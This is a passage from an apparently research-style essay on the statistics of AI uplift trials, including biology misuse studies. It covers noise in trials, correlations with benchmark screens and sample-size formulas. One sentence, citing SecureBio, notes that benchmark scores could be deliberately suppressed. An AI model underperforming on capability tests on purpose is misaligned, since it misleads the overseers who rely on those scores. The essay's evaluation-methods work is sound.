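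*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a broader version, with people using each new model to complete about 50 fixed tasks. If the tasks averaged an hour each, one round would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in fields such as AI research. Two or three engineers could do each task to give a better estimate. The proposal relies on estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI, rather than having anyone do them that way. Those estimates could be badly wrong, but the same error would apply to every model, so it would cancel out in comparisons between models.

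### Why compare two models directly

A trial that compares two models shows directly whether the one with the higher score on a capability screen also helps people more. If Ā and B̄ are the average results with the two models and C̄ is the average without AI, the difference between their uplifts is

(Ā − C̄) − (B̄ − C̄) = Ā − B̄.

Comparing two models directly doesn't require a group without AI, so researchers can assign everyone to one of the models. Suppose they have 60 people whose individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. If they test each model in a separate trial with its own control group, each of the four groups has 15 people, and the standard error of the difference between the models is σ√(4/15) ≈ 0.52σ. If they put all 60 people in a single trial of the two models, it is σ√(2/30) ≈ 0.26σ. The separate trials would need 240 people to match that. This is one reason Anthropic's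 comparisons between models in the same trial are more reliable than its comparisons between trials.

A direct comparison also avoids the recruitment problem in METR's follow-up, since nobody has to work without AI. If both models have the same interface, researchers may be able to hide which one each participant is using, which is impossible when one group has no AI. Adding a model to an existing trial can be cheap because, as METR notes in its essay on the Active Site trial, most costs are fixed. Once participants are in place, giving some of them another model is straightforward.

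Such a trial cannot measure uplift over no AI at all. The pilot's result, that people were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, would mean they were 3.6 times as fast as people without AI if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, but slightly slower than people without AI if Opus 4.6 halved it. The trial of Beam and Kimi K3 had the same limitation.

Researchers could link a direct comparison of two models to an earlier trial that had a control group. If an older model doubled people's speed in one trial, and a newer model was 1.8 times as fast as the older one in another, the combined estimate is again 3.6. The errors also combine, so with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the interval would run from about 1.8 to 7.3. The calculation also assumes that the two trials had similar tasks and participants.

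Two models can both help developers a lot even if the difference between them is small. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard on what happened when an American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026. For about two and a half weeks, developers went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, and the rate at which projects accepted their work barely changed. Starting to use a coding agent at all was associated with a much larger increase. These findings don't contradict METR's pilot, because the older model and the outcome were different and the developers were not randomly assigned.

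Comparing a single pair of models is also a weak test of a screen. Fable 5 is newer than Opus 4.6, and newer models usually score higher on nearly every benchmark, so METR's result would agree with a good screen and with many irrelevant ones. A more demanding test would compare two models of similar general ability whose scores on the screen are very different. The number of participants needed depends mainly on the size of the difference between models that the researchers want to detect.

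### What carries over to misuse trials

Fixed tasks are easy to use in biology trials, which already have them. When researchers choose the tasks, participants cannot hold back the ones where AI would help most. People may still refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI, or they may join and secretly use it when it is not allowed. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found 3 cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Screen recordings could also help detect cheating in biology trials, at least while participants are at a computer.

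A trial with fixed tasks misses one way AI can help. In a note on task substitution, METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people already did, uplift on new tasks, and uplift in the value of their work. These can differ greatly because people with AI may choose different work. Suppose there are two ways to reach a goal. The first takes 100 hours without AI and 90 with it, and the second takes 300 hours without AI and 60 with it. A person without AI would choose the first and a person with AI the second, so the real speed-up is 100/60 ≈ 1.7. A trial would measure a speed-up of 1.1 on the first method and 5 on the second. An attacker is also free to choose the method that AI helps with most.

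Continuous outcomes, such as completion times or measured performance, would help misuse trials considerably. Suppose everyone has an underlying score that follows a normal distribution, AI raises all the scores slightly, and anyone above a cut-off counts as a success. Compared with analysing the scores themselves, counting successes keeps only a fraction

φ(z)² / [p(1 − p)]

of the information, where p is the success rate, z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the average, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. If half the participants succeed, the fraction is 0.64. If 6% succeed, as in the Active Site trial, it is about 0.25, so a trial that counts successes needs four times as many people.

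The gain is smaller when most people make no measurable progress. Almost anyone who can program can make a slow script somewhat faster, but most novices in the Active Site trial never produced a virus, so their completion times showed only that they had not finished. A continuous measure can also be a poor proxy. If AI helps everyone with the early steps but nobody with the last one, the average score will rise without any increase in danger. METR's pilot had less of this problem because the script's running time was the outcome of interest. A computer could also measure it without human graders.

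Repeated measures were the main strength of the developer trials, but they are the part of the design that carries over least well to trials of novices learning lab work. The developers already knew their projects, and fixing one bug usually taught them little about the next. A novice who learns to grow cells with AI still knows how to grow them after losing access to it, so that person's later results don't show what they could have done without AI.

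Medical researchers often deal with practice effects by reversing the order for half the participants, in what they call a crossover trial. Half the novices would do the task with AI first and then without it, and the other half would do the opposite. If the true effect of AI is τ, the average measured effect is

τ + (c₀ − c₁)/2,

where c₁ is how much a first attempt with AI improves the second attempt, and c₀ is how much a first attempt without AI improves it. If people learn equally from both, practice cancels out. But if AI raises success by 20 percentage points, and a first attempt with AI improves the second by 10 points more than a first attempt without it, the trial will find an effect of only 15 points. The better the AI is at teaching, the more the trial will understate its benefit.

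Giving people a different task each time, as the Scale AI trial did, reduces the problem, but laboratory tasks share basic skills such as measuring liquids, and they can take weeks, which leaves time for only a few. Adjusting for a skill test taken beforehand is more practical. Novices probably couldn't forecast their own laboratory times as well as the developers forecast theirs, but a short practical test might predict those times. If its scores correlated at 0.5 with the final results, adjusting for them would remove about a quarter of the variance, and nobody would have to do the main task twice.

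## How trial noise weakens the measured link with automated scores

Better designs reduce the noise in trials but never remove it, and the remaining noise affects any comparison between trials and capability screens. Suppose researchers test several models in trials and want to know whether those with higher screen scores gave people more uplift. They calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the two measures rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Random error in the trials pulls this correlation towards zero, so a screen that predicts uplift well can appear to predict it poorly.

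### Why noise shrinks a correlation

Let u be a model's true uplift, expressed as the logarithm of the risk ratio, and let s be its true level on whatever the screen measures. Researchers observe neither of these. They observe y = u + e from the trial and x = s + d from the screen, where e and d are random errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they do not affect how x and y vary together on average. But they make both x and y more spread out, and a correlation is calculated by dividing by both spreads. The result is

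observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ),

where Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the screen and the trials. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences and not noise. For the trials it is

Rᵧ = σ² / (σ² + SE²),

where σ is the standard deviation of true uplift between models and SE is the standard error of each trial.

Suppose σ is 0.3, so a typical model's risk ratio is about 1.35 times higher or lower than average. If each trial has a standard error of 0.65, about that of the Active Site trial, reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.4225) ≈ 0.18. With a perfectly reliable screen, a true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.8 × √0.18 ≈ 0.34.

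| Standard error of each trial | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.8 | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 19 |
| 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 68 |

(The calculations use unrounded correlations.)

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The screen accounts for 64% of the differences in uplift, but in the noisiest trials it would appear to account for only 11%.

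These figures depend on σ. If models differed twice as much in how much they help people, the noisiest trials would show a correlation of 0.54 instead of 0.34. Noise in the screen matters much less. If scores on the Virology Capabilities Test had a standard deviation of 10 points between models and a standard error of 3 points, the screen's reliability would be 0.92, and the observed correlation would fall only from 0.34 to 0.32.

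Noise weakens the correlation more when both measurements come from trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating a proxy task by checking that uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on another task. If trials of both tasks had a reliability of 0.18, even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of about 0.18 and fail.

Errors that the screen and the trial share, as when both use the same questions, can instead make the correlation look too strong.

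### How many models a check needs

Researchers calculate this correlation across a small sample of models. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the automated screen could be excellent, useless, or rank models in roughly the wrong order.

To be statistically significant with eight models, a correlation must be at least 0.71. If the expected correlation is 0.34, researchers would get a significant result only about 12% of the time. The number of models needed for 80% power is approximately

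n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]²,

where r is the expected correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function that makes the error in a correlation close to normal. This gives the last column of the table.

METR suggests running two in-depth trials a year. With four models in each, testing 68 models would take eight and a half years, and the first results would be long out of date by the end.

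Testing fewer models in larger trials would take more people overall. Reducing the standard error from 0.65 to 0.25 would take about 1,030 participants per trial instead of 153. Nineteen trials of that size would need about 19,600 people, compared with 10,400 for 68 trials the size of Active Site's. Testing many models roughly is a more efficient way to estimate a correlation than testing a few precisely, but only if there are enough models to test.

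Comparing every model with the same control group is a less expensive way to reduce the noise. Any error in the control group's result then cancels out, as it does in a direct comparison of two models. Only the noise in each AI group remains, which is √(1/4 − 1/77) ≈ 0.49 for a group like Active Site's. The expected correlation rises to 0.42, and the number of models needed falls from 68 to 43.

### Telling a good screen from general progress

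These numbers apply to showing that a screen is better than nothing. Showing that it is better than another benchmark is much harder, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs. A single factor accounted for most of what the benchmarks had in common, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. If uplift has also grown over time, almost any benchmark will appear to predict it.

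Suppose a virology screen has a true correlation of 0.8 with uplift, and a general benchmark predicts uplift only because it correlates at 0.79 with the virology screen. The general benchmark's true correlation with uplift is then 0.8 × 0.79 ≈ 0.63. In trials with a standard error of 0.65, the measured correlations would fall to 0.34 for the screen and 0.26 for the benchmark. By a standard approximation, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 600 models, and about 50 even if the trials had no noise.

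One safeguard is to check whether a screen predicts anything beyond general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) does this for tests of common sense, adjusting for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. It also tests predictions on model families left out of the analysis, since models from one developer tend to resemble each other. Common-sense scores unevenly predicted performance on other language tasks. The same checks would suit uplift, but they need far more models than current trials include.

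### Similar models and benchmark ceilings

The measured correlation also weakens when researchers test only models with similar scores, because the models differ less but the trial noise stays the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

In the example with a standard error of 0.65, halving the spread of screen scores would reduce the observed correlation from 0.34 to 0.18 and raise the number of models needed from 68 to about 250. Doubling the spread would raise the correlation to 0.58 and reduce the number of models needed to 21.

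Safety trials usually cover a narrow range of capability because researchers want to know about the most capable models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the Active Site team chose its models for their performance on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. That makes sense for estimating the risk from the best models, but it is a poor way to test whether benchmark scores predict trial results. Researchers validating a screen should include some weaker models. The result might still mislead them if the screen can distinguish an old model from a new one but not between two recent ones.

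A benchmark's ceiling also restricts the range of scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the variation between models disappears as they approach the maximum score. Zhu cites a survey in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. The differences that remain near the ceiling are more likely to be noise. If noise accounted for half of the remaining variation in screen scores, the expected correlation would drop from 0.34 to 0.24, and the check would need nearly 140 models. Scoring only the hard questions, where Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated, can restore some of the spread.

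Very easy or very hard trial tasks have a similar effect, because all the models then seem to give about the same uplift.

### When participants use several models

Many trials cannot contribute to a correlation because participants could use several models at once, as in the Active Site and Scale AI trials. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because someone misusing AI could check one model's answers against another's. In their trial, Claude Opus 4, one of the most capable models, became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

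Such a trial measures the uplift from a mixture of models, and a mixture has no screen score of its own. Researchers could average the models' scores, weighted by how much people used each one, or take the best model's score on the assumption that people would find that model. These choices can rank the same trials differently. Either way, the trial provides only one data point.

Comparing participants who preferred different models does not solve this, because they chose which model to use, just as they chose how much to use AI.

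Randomly assigning each participant to a single model, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, gives a result for each model, but it is less realistic and divides the sample. If Active Site had split its 77 AI users into three groups of about 26, and each person had a 5.2% chance of completing the core tasks, each group would have had a 25% chance of no successes.

### When "significant" stands in for "dangerous"

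Developers have to make decisions, so they may want to replace the correlation with a yes-or-no comparison. Under this comparison, a model counts as dangerous if its trial found significant uplift and safe if it didn't, and the automated screen is right if it gives the model the same label.

Suppose there are 50 dangerous models and 50 safe ones, and an automated screen classifies them all correctly. Each model also goes through a human trial with 36% power, the Active Site paper's figure for detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial gives a false positive for a safe model 5% of the time.

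| | Significant uplift | No significant uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Screen raises an alarm (50 dangerous models) | 18 | 32 |
| Screen raises no alarm (50 safe models) | 2.5 | 47.5 |

The trials confirm only 18 of the 50 alarms, or 36%. A researcher who took the trial results as ground truth would conclude that the screen gave 32 false alarms and missed two or three dangerous models, when all of these errors came from the trials.

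A screen that flagged models at random would not look much worse than a perfect one. Half of its 50 alarms would concern dangerous models. The trials would confirm, on average, 9 of those and 1.25 of the others, or about 21% of all its alarms, compared with 36% for a perfect screen.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect reference standard. If they know how often the reference is wrong, they can correct for it:

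share of alarms that are correct = (share confirmed − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate).

For the perfect screen this gives (0.36 − 0.05)/(0.36 − 0.05) = 100%, and for the random one, 50%. But the estimate is still very uncertain. Even with 50 alarms and a separate trial for each, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect screen would extend down to about 57%.

The correction also requires knowing the trials' power, which depends on the statistical test and on how dangerous the dangerous models are. If researchers assumed 36% power when the true power was 23%, the figure Fisher's exact test gives for the Active Site trial, they would calculate from the formula that only 58% of a perfect screen's alarms were correct.

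A simpler improvement is to allow "undecided" as a third answer. If researchers called a model safe only when it passed the kind of equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, most of the 32 apparent false alarms would become undecided. That result would be accurate but would give the developer little to act on.

### Why significant results exaggerate

Significant results from weak trials also overestimate the effect, as in the invented trial and the Los Alamos pilot. With a standard error of 0.65 and a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, an estimated risk ratio is significant only if it is at least e^(1.645 × 0.65) ≈ 2.9.

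| True risk ratio | Chance of a significant result | Average estimate when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 5% | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 28% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 52% | 4.9 |

(The calculations assume the same standard error in every row, and the averages are on the logarithmic scale, converted back to ratios.)

It is hard to tell from a significant result in such a trial which kind of model produced it. Significant estimates average 4.9 for a model that triples people's chances and 3.8 for a model that does nothing. If researchers compared only significant results with screen scores, they would remove most of the variation that the screen is supposed to predict.

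Four of the nine entries in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues give no effect size, and all four had non-significant results. A regression on the published ratios would have to leave those trials out. Developers could prevent this by reporting an estimate and a standard error for every trial, whether or not the result was significant.

### Correcting for the noise

Since the formula for attenuation says how much noise shrinks a correlation, researchers can reverse it:

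estimated true correlation = observed correlation / √(Rₓ × Rᵧ).

Dividing 0.34 by √0.18 gives back 0.8, but it also increases the uncertainty by the same factor. With eight models, the interval from −0.5 to 0.8 becomes −1.2 to 2.0, which extends beyond the possible range of a correlation, −1 to 1, at both ends. With 19 models and a standard error of 0.25, the corrected interval runs from 0.3 to 1.1, so the correction is informative only when the data were already fairly good.

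Researchers also have to estimate the reliability, usually by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the observed results. In the example, the variance between trials should be about 0.51, of which noise accounts for 0.42. But with only eight trials, the observed variance would fall below 0.42 by chance about 43% of the time. The estimated reliability would then be zero or negative, and the correction would be impossible.

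Repeating a trial of the same model gives a more direct measure of reliability. Anthropic nearly did this with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Vaccaro and colleagues list its uplift ratio as 2.1 in one trial of bioweapons planning and 1.5 in a later one, where Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.7. The difference between Sonnet 3.7's two results (0.6) was therefore larger than the difference between the two models in the later trial (0.2). Chance and changes to the trial could both have contributed, and either would reduce the correlation with a screen.

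Errors-in-variables models go further and describe the noise in each measurement. A simple version is

yᵢ = α + βsᵢ + vᵢ + eᵢ

xᵢ = sᵢ + dᵢ.

Here β is how much uplift rises with the quality the screen measures, and vᵢ is the part of model i's true uplift that the screen does not predict. The researcher supplies the sizes of the errors eᵢ and dᵢ, such as the published standard error of each trial. More precise trials get more weight. In the running example, a trial with a standard error of 0.25 would count nearly five times as much as one with 0.65.

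Noise in the screen makes the estimate of β too small on average, while noise in the trials only makes it less certain. This helps the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for forecasting uplift, since most of the noise is in the trials. But the uncertainty is large. In the example, a model one standard deviation higher on the screen should have a risk ratio 1.27 times as high. With eight models and a standard error of 0.65, the 95% confidence interval for that multiplier would run from about 0.8 to 2.

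Adding more benchmarks makes this worse. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, including both increases the standard error of each weight by about 60%. With nine trial results, a regression with eight benchmarks and a constant would normally fit the data exactly, even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift.

These methods cannot correct for bias. If a written plan is a poor proxy for laboratory work, a corrected correlation describes how well the screen would predict plan scores measured without error, rather than laboratory performance. The methods also need a standard error for each trial, which developers do not always publish.

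### Trials that compared many models

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) recommended running an evaluation with real users at least once to see which automatic measures correlate with it. A few trials outside biology have since tested enough models to attempt this.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no AI. Expert graders scored their work out of 7. Merali also had the models do the analytical and writing tasks alone, so automated and human results can be compared on the same tasks.

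The models' own grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), and the best averaged over 6. People without AI averaged 3.5 and people with AI about 4.3, but the grades of people with AI did not rise with their model's training compute (p ≈ 0.85). Their grades were higher than those of the weaker models working alone and lower than those of the strongest. On these tasks, an automated screen could have ranked the models correctly and still failed to predict which ones helped people do better work.

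Noise is only part of the explanation. Merali's figures imply that individual grades had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If half the participants did these tasks once each, and the models' compute typically varied by a factor of four, the trial could probably rule out grades rising with compute as steeply as they did for the models alone, but not half as steeply. The incentives may also have mattered, because participants earned a bonus for any grade of 5 or more but nothing extra for a 6 or 7.

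By contrast, each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8% (p ≈ 0.04), although the link with compute alone was not significant. So whether a model's ability predicts uplift can depend on which outcome the trial measures, and on the type of work. The earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested 13 models with 300 professional translators and found that a tenfold increase in compute raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and speed by 12.3%. Neither study used benchmark scores as the predictor.

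*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores with human results. In the study, 243 programmers were given either one of seven models or no AI, and had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. The main benchmark, HumanEval, is a set of small programming problems.

| Comparison of chat models | Difference on HumanEval | People were faster by | 95% confidence interval |
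|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b over CodeLlama-7b | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

The interval for the second comparison includes the 22.8% gain from the first, so the data do not show that the benefit shrank. Each condition had only about 25 to 35 people. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit beyond a certain point, and they may still be right.

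When the chat and autocomplete versions are combined, programmers saved 78 seconds per task with GPT-3.5, 64 with CodeLlama-34b and 60 with GPT-4o, and lost 10 with CodeLlama-7b. If GPT-4o counts as the strongest of the four, the rank correlation between model strength and time saved is 0.4. Ranking the four models at random would give a correlation at least that high 9 times in 24. The researchers also tested GPT-4o later than the other models and did not randomise participants between it and the others.

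*ChatBench* reports that a model's accuracy alone failed to predict the accuracy of people using it, even on the same questions. This finding and Merali's results on quality give us reason to doubt that the true correlation is as high as 0.8. A weak observed correlation in biology could therefore come from noisy trials, a weak real relationship or both, and we can only distinguish these with more precise trials.

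### The case for benchmarks and the case for trials

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to most conclusive: theoretical arguments, automated and other capability tests ("evals"), uplift trials, and actual incidents. It compares evals to laboratory tests of a drug, which come between a theory of how the drug works and a full clinical trial.

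SecureBio's case for benchmarks is mainly practical. It estimates that building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial with enough statistical power costs millions. Developers can also rerun a benchmark on every new model. A low score can help rule out danger if the model does badly despite serious efforts to draw out its best performance. SecureBio acknowledges that models may have seen the answers in training, that a developer could deliberately suppress scores, and that the link between scores and harm is poorly understood.

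METR's figures weaken the cost argument, since one of the two biology benchmarks it lists cost more than the Active Site trial. METR adds that models now overtake experts on most new benchmarks within months, so a benchmark meant to show that models are worse than experts soon needs replacing. Trials also include factors that benchmarks leave out, such as the user's skill. The Active Site paper notes that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often cannot.

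SecureBio also warns that a badly designed trial may lead people to conclude that there is no risk when they should conclude that "this design can't see the risk". This is a good reason not to rank evidence by type alone. The correlation between a trial's result and a model's true uplift is the square root of the trial's reliability. In the running example, that correlation is 0.42 for the trial, compared with 0.8 for the screen. If those figures were right, the screen would be better than the trial at identifying the more dangerous of two models. The trial's standard error would have to fall to about 0.22 to match the screen.

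But a screen cannot show how much uplift a model gives. A score of 60% could correspond to a risk ratio of 1.1 or 5, and only a trial can distinguish them. Even a noisy trial gives some information about the size of the uplift, and researchers can average trials of different models to estimate the general level of uplift with far fewer trials than they would need to estimate a correlation.

SecureBio hopes to find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that could be used in place of trial results. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use measurements such as antibody levels to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. SecureBio thinks that a small number of good trials could support a much larger and cheaper programme of automated monitoring. A small number of trials will not be enough if the monitoring relies on a correlation between overall scores and overall uplift.

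SecureBio's other, more promising suggestion is to record where a model's advice misled participants and check whether benchmark questions on the same step expose the same mistake. This gives researchers many observations from each trial instead of one. Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this when they traced failures in the DNA assembly task to wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give. A benchmark built from such mistakes would have a known connection to at least one trial. Researchers would still need a new trial to find out whether fixing the mistakes helps more people succeed.

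## How large a decisive trial would have to be

The size of that new trial depends on what researchers want it to settle. A trial is decisive if it would answer its question whichever way the results came out. Researchers might ask any of three questions:

- Does AI help? The trial needs enough people to detect the smallest effect that matters, usually with 80% power.
- Can a large effect be ruled out? The whole confidence interval has to lie below that effect.
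- Does one model help more than another? The trial has to detect the difference between two models, which is usually smaller than the difference between AI and no AI.

### The sample-size formula

Let p₀ be the base rate, p₁ the success rate with AI, and n the number of people in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n).

For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

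n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Adding 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of a significant result, because one estimate in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. The square brackets contain the variance of one person's result in each group. The last term is the square of the gap between the rates, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

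If AI raises success from 5% to 25%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.20² ≈ 46.1,

which rounds up to 47 people per group.

| Success rates compared | People per group | People per group with Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 47 | 59 |
| 5% and 20% | 73 | 88 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 219 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 318 | 350 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,139 | 1,239 |
| Two models, 15% and 20% | 903 | 945 |

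The last column uses a standard approximation. Fisher's test needs more people because successes come in whole numbers, so its false positive rate can't be set to exactly 5%. In small trials the actual rate is well below 5%, which reduces power.

METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. Detecting that uplift from a base rate of 5% would take 73 people per group, close to the size of the Active Site trial. Detecting a doubling of Active Site's 6.6% base rate would take more than four times as many people as that trial had.

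To detect a doubling from a low base rate, a trial needs 20 to 23 successes without AI and about twice as many with it, whether the base rate is 2% or 10%. The Active Site trial had nine successes in total.

Stricter standards require even larger trials. To detect the doubling from 6.6%, the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend requires 526 people per group instead of 318. The 0.005 significance threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires 539, and combining the two requires about 800. The one-sided test at 0.05 that Active Site used requires only 251. Under the guidelines, researchers should also plan for differences between subgroups, such as people with more and less experience of AI. Detecting a difference in effect between two equally sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect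 of the same size.

### Ruling out a large effect

To rule out a doubling, researchers need the upper limit of the risk ratio to be below 2. With a one-sided test at 0.05 and 80% power, the number of people per group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁] / [ln(R/r)]²,

where R is the ratio they want to exclude and r is the true ratio. With a base rate of 6.6% and an AI that makes no difference (r = 1), excluding a doubling takes about 365 people per group.

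Ruling out a gain of 6.6 percentage points takes only about 175 people per group. Ruling out a doubling sounds equivalent but takes more people, because its margin depends on the base rate, which the trial also has to estimate, while a margin in points is fixed in advance. A developer should therefore decide before the trial whether its safety limit is a ratio or a number of points.

The calculation also assumes that the AI provides no uplift. If it helps a little, the true ratio is closer to 2 and harder to distinguish from it. Ruling out a doubling would take about 880 people per group at a true ratio of 1.32, the pooled estimate for Active Site's core tasks, and about 1,740 at a ratio of 1.5. If a model provides modest uplift, a trial of realistic size may be unable to rule out a doubling.

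Very large effects are much easier to exclude. If the AI has no effect, ruling out a fivefold increase from 6.6% takes about 70 people per group, and the Active Site trial ruled out an increase that large. But at a base rate of 1%, the same formula gives about 475 people per group.

Some decision rules prevent a trial from being decisive at any size. Gupta and colleagues, in their trial for Amazon, counted uplift as "material" only if it was significant after a Bonferroni correction, equaled at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. If the true gain is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured gain will fall short of 10% half the time, however many people take part. If the two comparisons were independent, both would reach 10% only a quarter of the time. The trial found no material uplift in biology, but the rule could easily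 miss a gain that only just matters. A better rule would declare no material uplift only if the confidence interval excluded gains of 10% or more.

The same trial had 527 participants, but dividing them among four kinds of weapon and three groups left only 35 to 49 people in each combination.

### Comparing two models

A trial with 903 people per model, the number in the table, would detect an improvement in the success rate from 15% to 20%, which is a third more successes. The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* tested two models with ten people each.

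If researchers could measure everyone's progress on a continuous scale, detecting the same improvement would take about 415 people per model. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation on that scale would take only 63 per model, which is why METR could learn something from its fixed-task pilot. A laboratory trial that counts full successes could tell an excellent model from a poor one, but probably not one release from the next.

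### Easier end-points and pooled tasks

A trial needs fewer people when about half the control group succeeds than when few do. If AI doubles the odds of success, detecting the effect takes 400 people per group when 6.6% of the control group succeeds, and 134 when 50% does. Recording how far each person got, rather than only whether they succeeded, would reduce this to about 100 per group if people were spread evenly across five stages and AI multiplied the odds by the same factor at every stage.

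An easier end-point is further from the real danger. Intermediate steps are also harder to score accurately than final products, as Rodriguez and colleagues found for the choice of DNA. Suppose 35% of one group and 55% of the other make the right choice. With accurate scoring, 94 people per group are enough to detect the difference. If the scoring passes 85% of those who chose wrongly, as it did in the Active Site trial, the number needed rises to about 1,300 per group.

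Pooling several tasks gets more information from each person. If 100 people each do five similar tasks, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.4, the design effect is 2.6 and the 500 results carry about as much information as 192 independent ones. That nearly halves the number of people needed. But the pooled result measures performance on an average task, and a developer may care more about whether anyone can complete the whole sequence.

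Pooling also leaves uncertainty about the effect of AI on tasks outside the trial. If the effect varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, a trial with five tasks would have a standard error of at least 0.3/√5 ≈ 0.13, even with unlimited participants. The confidence interval for the effect on a typical task would then run from the estimate divided by about 1.3 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.3.

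### Using measured skill

Adjusting for skill works well when the outcome is a score or a completion time, but it helps much less when success is rare, because even skilled people usually fail and so skill doesn't predict much. In the Active Site trial, a non-verbal reasoning score one standard deviation higher went with roughly double the odds of growing cells. If the same were true of the core sequence, adjusting for the reasoning score would reduce the number of people needed by about 10% at a base rate of 50%, but by only about 3% at a base rate of 6.6%.

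Researchers could make better use of the test by recruiting people who do well on it, which medical researchers call enrichment. On the same assumption, people one standard deviation above average would have a base rate of about 10%, and detecting a doubling would take about 190 people per group instead of 318. The result would then apply only to capable novices. This may be an advantage for a safety assessment, since developers worry most about attackers who have some chance of success.

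Having the same people work with and without AI reduces the number of participants needed even further in programming trials, but novices keep what they have learned when they lose access to the model.

### Sharing a control group

Suppose researchers want to test three models, each of which might raise success from 5% to 20%. Three separate trials would need six groups of 73, or 438 people. One trial with a shared control group would need four groups of 73, or 292 people.

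The three comparisons then depend on the same controls. With 73 controls and a base rate of 5%, there is about an 11% chance that at most one control succeeds, in which case all three models would look several times more useful than they are. This error cancels out when researchers compare the models with each other, but not when they estimate how much each one helps.

Testing several models may also require a correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for three would increase the total from 292 to 388 and remove about two-thirds of the saving. A developer interested only in its own model does not need to correct for the others, but someone who tests many models and announces the most dangerous one does.

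*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes two online studies in which groups of three people discussed how to allocate money to charity with the help of an AI facilitator. The first study compared three models, so it used a significance threshold of 0.05/3 for each comparison. It recruited 258 people, or 86 groups, the number the formula for paired comparisons requires to detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations with 80% power. Only 68 groups finished, which would reduce the power to about 69%. The second study compared two ways of instructing the facilitator with a shared baseline that had no facilitator. It looked for a smaller effect and recruited 796 people, of whom 675 finished.

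The second study paid participants $15 an hour for sessions that averaged 53 minutes, for a total of roughly $10,000. Large samples are affordable when the task is short and needs only a web browser.

Gupta and colleagues enlarged their control group in another way, by also counting the first-day plans of the people who later revised them with the model. In biology this gave 90 controls for the 49 people who used the model from the start, which made the standard error about 14% smaller than with the separate control group of 45 alone.

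### Pilots and adaptive recruitment

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found a base rate far below the planned one, so it suggests that future trials may need larger pilots or more time for participants to finish. Longer trials raise the base rate, but they also change the question the trial answers, as the calculations on time windows showed.

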